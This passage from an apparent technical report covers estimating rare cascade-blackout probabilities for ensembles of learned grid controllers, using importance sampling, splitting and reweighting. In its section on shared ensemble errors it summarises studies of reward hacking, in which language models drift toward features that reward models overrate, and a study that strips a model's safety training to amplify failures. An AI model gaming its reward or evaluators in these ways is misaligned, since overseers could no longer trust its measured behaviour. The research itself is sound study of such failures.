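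A small number of seeds can mislead even on ordinary benchmarks. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained agents with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. On average, the confidence interval narrowed about fourfold between two and five seeds, and *CRAX* concludes that more seeds add little on most tasks. It also warns that a few seeds can understate the variance. On three tasks, the interval at ten seeds was still about six times as wide as on the two easiest tasks. The advice about five seeds concerns the precision of an average. Applying it to cascade probabilities would be risky, because one policy in ten can account for two thirds of the cascades.

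### How many runs per policy

Training and simulation usually compete for the same computers. Let one training run cost T and one simulated history cost R, so that M policies with N histories each cost M(T + NR). For a fixed budget, M is the budget divided by T + NR, and the variance of the estimated mean is proportional to

(B + W/N)(T + NR) = BT + WR + BRN + WT/N.

Only the last two terms depend on N. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

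N = √((T/R) · (W/B)).

In the example, W/B is 0.0095/0.0004, or 23.75. If training one policy takes as much computation as running 1,000 histories, the best N is √(1,000 × 23.75), or about 154. Training ten policies and running 1,000 histories with each takes as much computation as running 20,000 histories. The same amount of computation is enough for 17 policies with 154 histories each, which lowers the standard error from 0.0064 to 0.0052.

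The exact number of histories per policy is not critical, because the standard error for that budget is about 0.0056 with either 50 or 500. A rough estimate of W/B from a small pilot study is therefore good enough.

Training a policy can take far more than 1,000 times as long as simulating a cascade history. Ghasemloo and colleagues note that simulation often takes most of the computation when analysts refit simple input distributions, but that retraining learned components can take as much or more. If training takes 48 hours, the limit in the grid benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues, and a cascade history takes one second on the same machine, the best N is about 2,000. The formula does not apply if the policies already exist and no more will be trained. In that case, the modeller should run each policy until W/N is small compared with B.

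A study that mainly aims to estimate B needs a different allocation, with several histories per policy even if training took no compute. Zhang and Chen derive the best allocation for the uncorrected variance estimate when only simulation runs use compute. With 10,000 runs and the fitted beta distribution, their formula gives about 80 runs for each of 126 policies. As the total number of runs grows, both numbers should increase, because only more runs per policy can reduce the bias. Subtracting the noise removes that bias, so a modeller who does this can use a larger share of any extra runs to add policies.

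### Probability of frequency

Nuclear risk analysts faced the problem of uncertain probabilities decades ago. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish two meanings of "probability", which they call frequency and probability. A frequency is the result of a repeated experiment, real or hypothetical, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, while a probability is a degree of confidence. Someone who has not yet tossed the coin can express their prediction of the frequency as a probability curve, a format Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". The average of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss.

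In these terms, p(π) is a frequency, because anyone with the policy could estimate it to any precision by running more histories. The policy distribution gives the probability curve over that frequency, and the curve's mean, m, is the probability of a cascade in the next event.

Kaplan and Garrick apply the idea to a range of damage levels. For each level, they plot how often an accident at least that severe occurs. Because these frequencies are uncertain, the plot is a family of curves. A cascade modeller can draw the same diagram from existing results. The modeller calculates each policy's share of histories above each cascade size, then reports the median and the 90th percentile across policies at each size. The percentile curve may not match any one policy's curve, since one policy may cause the most small cascades and another the most large ones.

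If probability means confidence, however, a probability of a probability seems redundant. Someone might give a controller an 80% chance of never causing a cascade and a 20% chance of causing one in 5% of events. They should accept the same bet on the next event as someone who is certain that the controller causes a cascade in 1% of events. Kaplan and Garrick consider a version of this objection. Audiences often ask analysts how confident they are in a risk curve, but the question seems to have no answer if the curve already expresses confidence. Kaplan and Garrick reply that the inner quantity is a frequency, so the outer probability describes confidence about something measurable.

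This reply seems right for p(π), because the two people in the example should react differently to the outcome of the next event even though they give it the same probability. After one cascade, the first should be certain that the controller is the dangerous kind and raise the probability of another cascade from 1% to 5%, while the second has no reason to change it. With the extra layer, we can work out how to learn from experience, which we can't do from the 1% alone.

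The reply does not justify adding further layers. Suppose a modeller gives PPO a probability of 0.6 but is unsure whether 0.6 or 0.5 is better. No experiment measures a correct value for that probability, so the modeller can average the two without losing anything. Checking how much the result changes with either number is still useful, because another modeller may choose differently. Public information about a vendor does not determine the probability that it uses PPO, so in this case it is hard to accept Kaplan and Garrick's argument that two rational analysts with the same information must arrive at the same curve.

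### When the mean is enough

Some decisions depend only on m. In *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, Valdettaro and Faisal (2024) study treatment decisions for intensive-care patients and follow the standard rule of Bayesian decision theory, choosing the option with the highest expected value. If every cascade costs the same and the company must choose a controller now and keep it, the expected cost over 100 storms is 100 × m × the cost of one cascade. Under this rule, the spread of p(π) does not affect the choice.

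How risk is spread across the policies matters when the cost is not proportional to the number of cascades. An insurer with reserves for one large blackout may care mainly about the chance of at least one. As in the earlier example of a hundred storms, that chance is lower when a few policies account for most of the risk. It is 33% under the fitted beta distribution, compared with 63% if all policies are equally risky.

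The distribution also determines how useful a test of the controller is. Suppose the company's present manual procedure has a cascade probability of 0.012. With the two-type distribution, a reliable test lets the company keep the manual procedure in the 20% of cases where the network is dangerous. This cuts the overall cascade probability from 0.01 to 0.2 × 0.012, or 0.0024.

A regulator may instead limit p(π) for each installed controller, in which case the upper percentiles matter. Wilks's rule can bound a percentile, but not the cascade probabilities of the policies beyond it. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) covers both a percentile of the simulation's mean output and the average beyond that percentile. Under the fitted beta distribution, the worst 5% of policies have an average cascade probability of 0.08 and cause 39% of all cascades. The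 worst simulated rates, like the best test scores, are partly due to chance, so the modeller should estimate such an average from a fresh set of histories.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) argues that analysts should always give decision-makers probability curves. This takes almost no extra work for a policy ensemble, because the nested simulation has already produced a rate for every policy. Listing the ten counts next to the mean of 1% would show readers that 66 of the 100 cascades came from a single policy.

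## Estimating cascades too rare to simulate directly

The ten-policy example had an average cascade probability of 1%, and 1,000 histories per policy were enough to identify the dangerous ones. Very large blackouts may be a thousand times rarer. If p(π) is 0.00001, a sample of 1,000 histories has a 99% chance of containing no cascade, and every policy in the ensemble looks equally safe.

For rare cascades, the observed share K/N has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). Reducing this error to 10% therefore takes about 100/p histories, or ten million for a probability of 0.00001. An ensemble of ten policies would need a hundred million, which is about three years of computing at one second per history. Importance sampling and splitting can both achieve the same precision with far fewer histories.

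### A cascade of three lines

Suppose a storm disconnects line A with probability 0.01. The controller's response leaves line B at 101% of its limit, so B trips with probability 0.02 under the 2(ρ − 1) rule described earlier. If it does, line C rises to 102.5% of its limit and trips with probability 0.05. Losing all three lines counts as a large cascade, so p(π) is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.00001.

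Importance sampling makes the dangerous chance events more frequent in the simulation, then gives each history a weight that corrects for this. Let P be a history's real probability and Q its probability under the altered settings, which are called the proposal. The weight and the estimate are

w = P/Q and p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ,

where Yᵢ is 1 if history i ends in a large cascade and 0 if it does not. A history that turns up a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth, so the estimate is right on average. This requires the proposal to give some probability to every history that could end in a cascade.

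In the example, the modeller might raise all three probabilities to 0.5. One history in eight then ends in a cascade, with a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.02/0.5) × (0.05/0.5), or 0.00008. Multiplying that weight by one eighth gives 0.00001, the true probability of a cascade. Reducing the error to 10% now takes 700 histories instead of ten million.

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies the histories that come closest to a cascade. The modeller simulates 16,700 storms, about 167 of which disconnect line A, and saves the simulator's state whenever that happens. The modeller then runs 16,700 continuations from those saved states, about 334 of which lose line B, and saves the state at each of those losses. A further 16,700 continuations start from the new saved states, and about 835 of them lose line C. Multiplying the three fractions gives p(π) with an error of about 10%, from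 roughly 50,000 partial runs.

Importance sampling took less computation here only because we knew in advance which events led to the cascade. *Short-Term Reliability Evaluation of Generating Systems Using Fixed-Effort Generalized Splitting* (2020) lists not having to find a good proposal as a main advantage of splitting. The paper uses a decreasing series of electricity demands as its levels, ending at the actual demand. For a cascade, the number of lines lost is a natural choice of level.

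Splitting works with any controller, as long as every copy keeps the policy it started with and gets fresh random numbers. It helps little if a policy can black out the grid with a single switching action from a normal state, because there is no intermediate state to copy.

### Learning from weaker agents

A good proposal has to make failures common, but a modeller who has never seen the controller fail doesn't know which cases to sample. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using failures from earlier versions of the same agent. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random starting pose. The finished agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but it had fallen much more often during training, and the training log recorded the starting pose each time.

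They trained a network f(x) on this log to predict the probability of a fall from a starting pose x. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that its predictions could account for how weak the agent had been. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median across five agents was 33 episodes. The search took about six minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing, although training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Random testing would have needed more episodes than the agent's training to have a 95% chance of finding even one fall.

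Estimating the probability of a fall requires a proposal with known weights. Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary random pose and keep it with probability √f(x), otherwise drawing another. If Z is the average of √f(x) over ordinary poses, a pose that they keep has weight Z/√f(x), and the estimate from n episodes is

p̂ = (1/n) Σₜ Z·Yₜ/√f(xₜ),

where Yₜ is 1 if the agent falls in episode t. The square root comes from minimising the variance, which depends on the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all poses. This sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x). A pose from which the agent always falls then comes up ten times as often as an equally common pose from which it falls 1% of the time, not a hundred times as often.

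On the humanoid task, estimating the probability of failure to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for plain simulation. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the roughly 3,000-fold reduction for finding a failure, because an estimate has to account for every way of falling rather than stopping at the first fall.

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures, but not that they fail equally often. If the weaker agents are a thousand times more likely to fall from every pose, f is a thousand times too high everywhere, but the error cancels between Z and √f(x). But if they fall from different poses than the finished agent does, the proposal concentrates on the wrong poses.

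Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this assumption on another humanoid agent in *DreamTest*. They ran the finished agent from 10,658 starting states in its training log. By my calculation from their figures, it fell from about 40% of the states that had led to a fall in training and about 4% of the others. The log was therefore a useful guide, but more than half of its failures did not recur, and 406 states that had been safe in training led to falls. Some of these changes are due to chance, since each state had only one run per agent.

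A grid modeller could train a similar predictor on the load, weather and initial outages of each training episode. Agents usually fail often to keep the grid running early in training, so there would be many failures to learn from. These may not resemble a finished controller's failures, particularly if training used only small initial outages and the study concerns large ones.

### Better proposals

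Several later methods find failures faster without estimating how likely they are. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) replaced random draws with a search that gradually changes a test to raise its predicted risk, and found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling. Xu and colleagues train a model that predicts the whole episode, including the agent's actions. With 50 simulator runs on a self-driving task, their method found 12.2 new failures on average, compared with 6.8 for the best earlier predictor and fewer than one for random testing. These methods' scores rank the tests but are not probabilities. A modeller could still build a proposal distribution from them, because any positive score gives an unbiased estimate, though a poor score makes the estimate noisy.

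Choosing only the starting state is a limitation for cascades, where much of the chance comes later. Changing every later random event at once doesn't work well either, since the weights become extremely uneven. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network that chooses how to alter the disturbance at each step, given the system's current state. In a grid, such a proposal could raise the trip probability of line B only after line A has gone. If d(x|s) is the real probability of disturbance x in state s and q(x|s) the altered one, the weight is

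w = ∏ₜ d(xₜ|sₜ)/q(xₜ|sₜ).

The controller's action probabilities appear in both P and Q and cancel, so the modeller only needs to run the controller, without calculating them.

Delecki and colleagues tested this on four systems with failure probabilities between 0.00002 and 0.00007, including a pedestrian crossing and a fighter jet's ground-avoidance system. With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the average error was between 6% and 18%. Plain simulation had errors of 28% to 81%.

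One of their comparisons shows how importance sampling can mislead. In the pendulum task, the pendulum could fall left or right, but a simpler proposal distribution, which used the same disturbance settings in every state, learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about five percentage points over ten repetitions, so repeating the study would not have revealed the error.

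Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied the idea of borrowing failures to language models. They undo a model's safety training step by step, and continue further in the same direction, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Reweighting the same failures was more accurate when they took a single form, but it was sometimes far off when they took several, because the altered model did not always reproduce them all. The extrapolation depends on the failure rate changing smoothly as the model is altered, and a grid controller's failure rate may not change smoothly.

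### One proposal for a whole ensemble

Building a separate proposal for every member of an ensemble takes a lot of computation. Sharing one proposal avoids this and lets the modeller compare all the policies on the same storms. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes shared test cases for a similar reason, since developers commonly train several policies and generating tests for each is computationally demanding.

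Sharing the predictor worked when Uesato and colleagues compared 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent. Under plain simulation, 36 of the versions never failed during the tests, so the results could not separate them. The version selected using predictor-guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using plain simulation. However, these versions came from the same training run, and policies trained from different seeds may have less in common.

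Even closely related policies can fail in different places. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared a walking robot's original policy with an improved system that switches between that policy and a retrained copy. In 119,920 matched tests, the improved system succeeded in 681 where the original failed, but failed in 335 where the original succeeded. A proposal distribution based only on the original's failures might rarely have sampled those 335.

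Suppose, for example, that a storm causes a northern fault with probability 0.001 or a southern fault with the same probability, but never both. Under policy 1, the northern fault always causes a cascade and the southern one never does. Under policy 2, the reverse is true, so both policies have a cascade probability of 0.001. The modeller tunes a separate proposal to each policy. Each proposal draws its policy's dangerous fault in 90% of runs and the other fault in one run in 100,000. The table shows the effect on the estimate when the modeller tests policy 2 with 1,000 runs.

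| Proposal | Probability of the southern fault per run | Weight of such a run | Chance that 1,000 runs contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities | 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
| Tuned to policy 1 | 0.00001 | 100 | 99% |
| 90% tuned to policy 1, 10% real | 0.00011 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 45% tuned to each policy, 10% real | 0.41 | 0.0025 | practically 0 |

With the proposal tuned to policy 1, the estimate for policy 2 is zero in 99% of studies. In most of the others it is 0.1, a hundred times too high. The method is still unbiased, but a single study is very likely to give a misleading estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

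A common safeguard is to mix some of the real distribution into the proposal. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this to keep the weights bounded, and He and colleagues mix in uniform sampling for a similar purpose. A 10% share of the real distribution keeps every weight below ten, which limits any one run's influence on the estimate. But failures that the rest of the proposal misses turn up only a tenth as often as in plain simulation, as the third row shows. Including a proposal tuned to each policy works much better. The weights must then use each run's probability under the whole mixture, whichever part produced it.

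With many policies, the modeller can group those that fail in similar places and give each group its own part of the mixture. If the mixture has M equally weighted parts, N runs from it are at least about as informative for each policy as N/M runs from the part tuned to that policy.

The weights only partly show whether an estimate is reliable. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². He and colleagues report a value of 12.4 for 50 trials on a physical robot arm, so a few heavily weighted trials accounted for much of the result. The check uses only the sampled runs, so it cannot detect a kind of failure that the proposal never drew.

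Another option for initial outages is the method of Rezaei and colleagues, which searches directly for minimal sets of line outages that cause a large blackout. A set is minimal if keeping any one of its lines in service prevents the large blackout. The method then adds up the probabilities of these sets and scales up the total to account for sets it has probably missed. On the Polish grid, it was at least a hundred times faster than plain simulation, and only 540 of about 4.2 million possible pairs of outages were dangerous. Testing every ensemble member on one member's list of dangerous pairs would quickly show how many of those pairs are dangerous for the others too, but it would miss pairs that are dangerous only for another member.

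### Reusing cascades for another policy

A shared proposal still requires a separate set of simulations for each policy. The modeller can sometimes avoid this by reweighting finished simulations. In *Quantifying the Influence of Component Failure Probability on Cascading Blackout Risk*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2017) did this for changes in equipment failure probabilities. They simulated 100,000 cascades on a 300-bus grid, which took 107 minutes. They then estimated the risk under 84,666 changes to the failure probabilities of one or two of the grid's 411 lines and transformers. For each change, they weighted every stored cascade by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This took about 20 minutes in total, whereas simulating each case again would have taken about 17 years.

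The same calculation can replace one policy with another. The probabilities of the grid's responses cancel, as they do when a log updates the ensemble. To estimate the cascade probability of policy π′ from histories produced by π, the weight is

w = ∏ₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ).

Suppose π waits with probability 0.1 in some state and π′ waits there with probability 0.4. A history in which the controller waited once in that state gets a weight of 4. Ten such waits give a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so one history could dominate the estimate. Reweighting therefore suits policies that are similar or make only a few decisions during a cascade. It also requires π to give nonzero probability to every action that π′ might take on the way to a cascade.

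Deterministic policies break this condition wherever they disagree. If π always opens a line in some state and π′ always waits, no history from π shows what happens after waiting. Every history that reaches the state gets a weight of zero, so the estimate omits the cascades that π′ would cause there. Many grid controllers always take their top-ranked action, so the modeller usually cannot reweight their histories.

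Some of the simulations can still be reused. If π′ would have chosen the same action as π at every step of a stored history, both policies produce the same outcome with the same random numbers. The modeller can check this by running the network of π′ on the stored states, which takes much less computation than calculating power flows, and then resimulate only the histories where the policies disagree, starting from the first disagreement. If the controllers stay idle most of the time, this could avoid a large share of the runs.

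Another possibility is to run a policy designed to produce useful data for the whole ensemble. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derive the best one for K policies. For a single decision, it chooses action a with probability proportional to

√(Σₖ πₖ(a)² r(a)²),

where r(a) is the result of the action. They prove that if the policies are similar enough, n runs of this policy can estimate each of them at least as precisely as n runs of its own. The modeller has to estimate r(a) first, which is difficult when the result is a rare cascade.

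A sampling policy can cover several deterministic policies by choosing at random between their actions, but few of its histories will match any one of those policies. If two deterministic policies disagree at ten steps and the sampling policy picks either action with equal probability, only one history in 1,024 matches a given policy throughout.

### When one policy supplies most of the risk

Precise estimates for every member are not always worth the effort. Suppose an ensemble has 100 equally weighted policies, 99 with a cascade probability of 0.0001 and one with 0.1. The average is

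(99 × 0.0001 + 0.1)/100 ≈ 0.0011,

and the one dangerous policy supplies 91% of it. If the modeller overestimated all 99 safe policies by a factor of two, the average would rise by only 9%.

The dangerous policy is also the easiest to measure. In 100 plain histories per policy, it would cause about ten cascades, while the other 99 policies would cause about one in total. A short plain simulation of every member is therefore sensible before building any proposal, and it also guards against a proposal that misses a very dangerous member's failures. Importance sampling and splitting are most useful when the plain runs contain no cascades for any member, or when the question is about the installed controller rather than the ensemble average.

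No method of simulating the members can account for a dangerous policy that is missing from the ensemble. Importance sampling can help if the danger depends on the training recipe. Suppose the modeller thinks a low redispatch penalty has a probability of 0.1 but is more likely to produce dangerous policies. They can train half the members with that penalty, then weight each of those by 0.2 and each of the others by 1.8. This doesn't work for seeds, because nobody can tell before training which ones will produce a dangerous policy.

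## Errors that every ensemble member shares

An ensemble may lack a dangerous policy because that policy is rare, in which case enough training runs will eventually produce it. But if the policy is missing because every member learned from the same simulator, reward and data, more training seeds do not help. The members can agree closely and all be wrong, so a small variance between policies is not evidence that a controller is safe.

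### How a whole ensemble can be wrong

A cascade study can be accurate even when every ensemble member makes the same error, because the simulation calculates the consequences of each policy's actions. If all ten members open the wrong line in a storm, all ten cause cascades in the simulation, and the modeller correctly reports a high probability of a cascade with a narrow spread. The estimate is wrong if the simulation does not reproduce the harm, or if the installed controller behaves differently from every member.

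The simulation is likely to miss the harm if it has the same fault as the training simulator. Suppose both let an overloaded line stay in service for 15 minutes, but relays on the real grid disconnect it after ten. Redispatch is expensive, so all ten policies learn to wait until the last five minutes in case the overload clears by itself. Their simulated cascade probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.002, but on the real grid all ten act too late to keep the line in service.

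An installed controller can differ from every ensemble member if the modeller guessed wrong about how it was trained, for example by assuming reinforcement learning when the vendor trained the network to copy operators. A training method that makes runs agree, such as QED, reduces the spread among members but doesn't correct the errors they share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the relation between disagreement and shared error for groups of AI judges that score the same responses. In the simplest case, each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the group's mean score, is

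σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The expected squared error of the mean score itself is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

With ten judges and independent errors (ρ = 0), the disagreement is 0.9σ² and the squared error is 0.1σ². With ρ = 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.09σ² but the squared error rises to 0.91σ², and adding judges cannot bring the squared error below 0.9σ². The paper concludes that the judges' scores cannot reveal an error they all share without an outside reference or further assumptions. The same is true of ten policies whose cascade probabilities all come from one simulator.

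### Twenty-five reward models

The best-known demonstration comes from language models. Their developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when several reward models replace one. They pretrained a small language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks included summarising forum posts and answering questions as a helpful assistant.

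The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points) and 69.2% on assistant responses (standard deviation 0.6 points). They differed much more when choosing among new responses. Given 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time. A model's winner received higher scores from models with the same pretraining seed than from models with other seeds, which suggests that models with the same seed also shared some errors.

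Groups of five reward models were more useful when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues used each group's average score to choose the best of many summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones using a larger reward model. The larger model scored the chosen summaries higher 90% of the time when the group's pretraining seeds differed, 87.3% when only the fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model did the choosing.

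Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common. Language models trained on their scores drifted towards features that the reward models overrated. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, training with every ensemble member made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the human preference data, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble's average score, and also with three of its five members individually. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples in their data, but that far from the data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

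The result matters for controllers because reinforcement learning pushes a grid agent towards actions that its simulator overrates, much as it pushed the language models towards responses that the reward models overrated. Ten agents trained with different seeds in the same simulator can therefore all exploit the same flaw. The robot arm policies that dropped a peg and caught it had exploited such a flaw, although only some seeds did so. The reward model experiment also shows that varying only the seeds of a late stage of training can miss differences that arise earlier. This applies to a vendor that starts from a pretrained network.

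The analogy is weaker in other respects. Most grid agents learn from scratch, so they have no pretraining seed to vary. A cascade study also runs every member separately through a model of the grid's physics, which can expose a shared mistake, whereas the reward models' scores had no such check during training. Training also pushed the language models toward outputs that exploited the reward models' errors, while storms occur regardless of a controller's weaknesses. Shared errors may therefore affect a working grid less often than they affected these language models, unless someone deliberately attacks the grid.

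### Whether disagreement warns of failure

Disagreement between ensemble members could still give warning of a failure. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs towards a coin and must avoid falling into lava. They trained five agents on the same small set of levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Each agent estimates its future reward, and they used the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates to predict falls.

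With ten training levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less for falls ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. An agent that has already jumped cannot avoid the lava, so an alarm one step before the fall may come too late, just as an alarm in the last round of a cascade would. Combining the five agents into one controller did not significantly reduce falls. In a simpler grid-world, where the lava was always one step from the dangerous action, averaging nine agents did reduce them.

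Two studies of image classifiers give reason to doubt that disagreement carries much information that a single network lacks. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks to recognise 200 kinds of object and tested them on images of other things. They compared the networks' disagreement with the entropy of one network's output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible labels. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate on a set of nature photographs was 90% for disagreement and 59% for entropy. Networks that are all unsure cannot disagree strongly, so disagreement is low for some of the least familiar images.

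Disagreement among ensemble members worked best on images that another team had selected because a trained network was confidently wrong about them. A grid controller that returns only its chosen action gives no measure of uncertainty, so disagreement may be more useful for such a controller than it was in most of these image tests.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirmed that ensembles disagree more on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, the ensembles disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. A single larger network also matched the ensemble's benefits. A survey from July, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rates ensembles as the gold standard, but notes that some single networks that measure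 distance from the training data detect unfamiliar inputs about as well and need less computation.

#### Good rankings with the wrong scale

Disagreement often identifies the less reliable predictions but understates how unreliable they are. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. On the body style used in training, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained only 68% of the true values. Widening the intervals by a factor of about three, which they fitted on 100 other cars, raised this to 95%. The widened intervals worked almost as well on two new body styles.

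Detecting unfamiliar cars was harder. A randomly chosen car of the new style more similar to the familiar cars had a 56% chance of producing more disagreement than a familiar car, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. For the less similar style, the chance was 88%. Pressure errors on that style were 35% larger than on familiar cars, but disagreement about pressure was only 11% larger.

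The correction required cars with known pressures. To correct the spread of p(π) in the same way, a modeller would need many installed controllers with known cascade probabilities, which nobody has.

Disagreement can understate error by much more when ensemble members share parameters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a model with five predictors that share 89% of their parameters. One step ahead, their squared error was 174 times what their disagreement implied. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps but still far too confident. However, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tests the same kind of robot model, found that disagreement tracks error within a single run. For a grid, this suggests using disagreement to choose which emergency states to ask the vendor about, but not to estimate how likely the controller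 is to fail in them.

#### Agreement on wrong answers

A unanimous ensemble can still be wrong often. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) tested three machine-fault classifiers under operating conditions missing from their training. The error rate was 28.7% when all three agreed and 72.9% when only two did. Agreement was therefore informative, but an engineer who trusted every unanimous answer would have accepted hundreds of wrong ones.

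Using different models does not necessarily remove shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 language models the same multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

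Errors overlapped less in *FailBench* (2026), which tested 13 models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. For an average pair, both models were wrong in 28% of the cases that at least one got wrong. Two models with independent errors would overlap this much only if each were wrong 44% of the time, so more accurate models with the same overlap must err together more often than they would by chance. Combining the best three improved accuracy only slightly.

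### Robot policies and single-policy scores

Two robotics papers from 2026 test disagreement between policies directly. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15 policies to handle laboratory glassware in simulation. A rule-based controller took over when the policies' actions persistently differed more than they usually did in successful runs. This raised the success rate from 93% to 99% for a ten-policy ensemble lifting an object, and from 42% to 68% for a 15-policy ensemble inserting a vial into a rack.

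Some failures never triggered the switch to the backup controller. A policy could leave a vial slightly out of place in the rack without the disagreement crossing the threshold, and the backup controller sometimes could not correct the vial's position afterwards. Shared training may have contributed. Each policy learned from a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, but software had generated all of a task's demonstrations from ten that people had recorded, so a situation missing from those ten could easily be missing from every policy's training data.

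Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether the alarm needs an ensemble. They used SmolVLA, the compact pretrained model also used in Cowling's experiments, on ten simulated household tasks. Their score uses only one trained policy. It uses the variance of a Gaussian process to measure how far the network's internal representation of a scene is from its representations of scenes in the training demonstrations.

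Across the ten tasks, the single-policy score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the failure rate, compared with 0.75 for the disagreement between two policies. It was also up to about 50 times faster to compute for a set of scenes. But the number of training demonstrations for each task had a correlation of 0.82, so both methods were mostly detecting which tasks the policy had been trained on.

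Neither method predicted failures within a task well, partly because the same starting position often led to success on one attempt and failure on the next. Given one starting position that led to failure and one that led to success, two-policy disagreement ranked them correctly 55% of the time, and the better of two single-policy scores did so 61% of the time. When Keller and colleagues changed the scenes, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, the figures rose to 75% and 79%. Some changes, such as slight noise in the images, triggered alarms without causing any failures. The study covers one type of policy in simulation with three seeds, so it does not show that the methods are equivalent in general.

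A vendor could calculate such a score and share only the result, which would show a modeller which emergency states are unfamiliar to the controller. The score cannot replace the outer loop of a cascade simulation, because it does not show how a differently trained policy would act or how often a cascade would follow. It can also miss a shared error in familiar states. In the relay example, all ten policies had been trained on overloaded lines thousands of times, but with the wrong time limit.

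### Varying what the members share

The most direct remedy is to change the ingredient that could be wrong. The retraining variants described earlier, such as other simulator settings or reward weights, do this for uncertainties the modeller has already listed. Eisenstein and colleagues' design shows how to measure whether an ingredient matters. A modeller could train five policies in each of five simulators, which takes no more training runs than 25 seeds in one simulator. Of the 300 possible pairs of policies, 50 share a simulator and 250 do not. If pairs from different simulators disagree much more than pairs that share one, an ensemble trained in any single simulator is too narrow.

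If the vendor is known to have trained its controller in a particular public simulator, policies trained in other simulators are a poor guide to that controller. The remaining risk is that the public simulator misrepresents the real grid, so the modeller should still train the ensemble in it but run every policy in several different cascade simulators. In the relay example, a cascade simulator with a ten-minute limit would show all ten policies acting too late.

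Varying an ingredient cannot reveal an error that all the variants share. If all five simulators use the same simplified power-flow equations, none will show a voltage collapse that those equations leave out. The reward models with different pretraining seeds had the same limitation because they all learned from the same human judgments.

### Testing the ensemble on another team's controller

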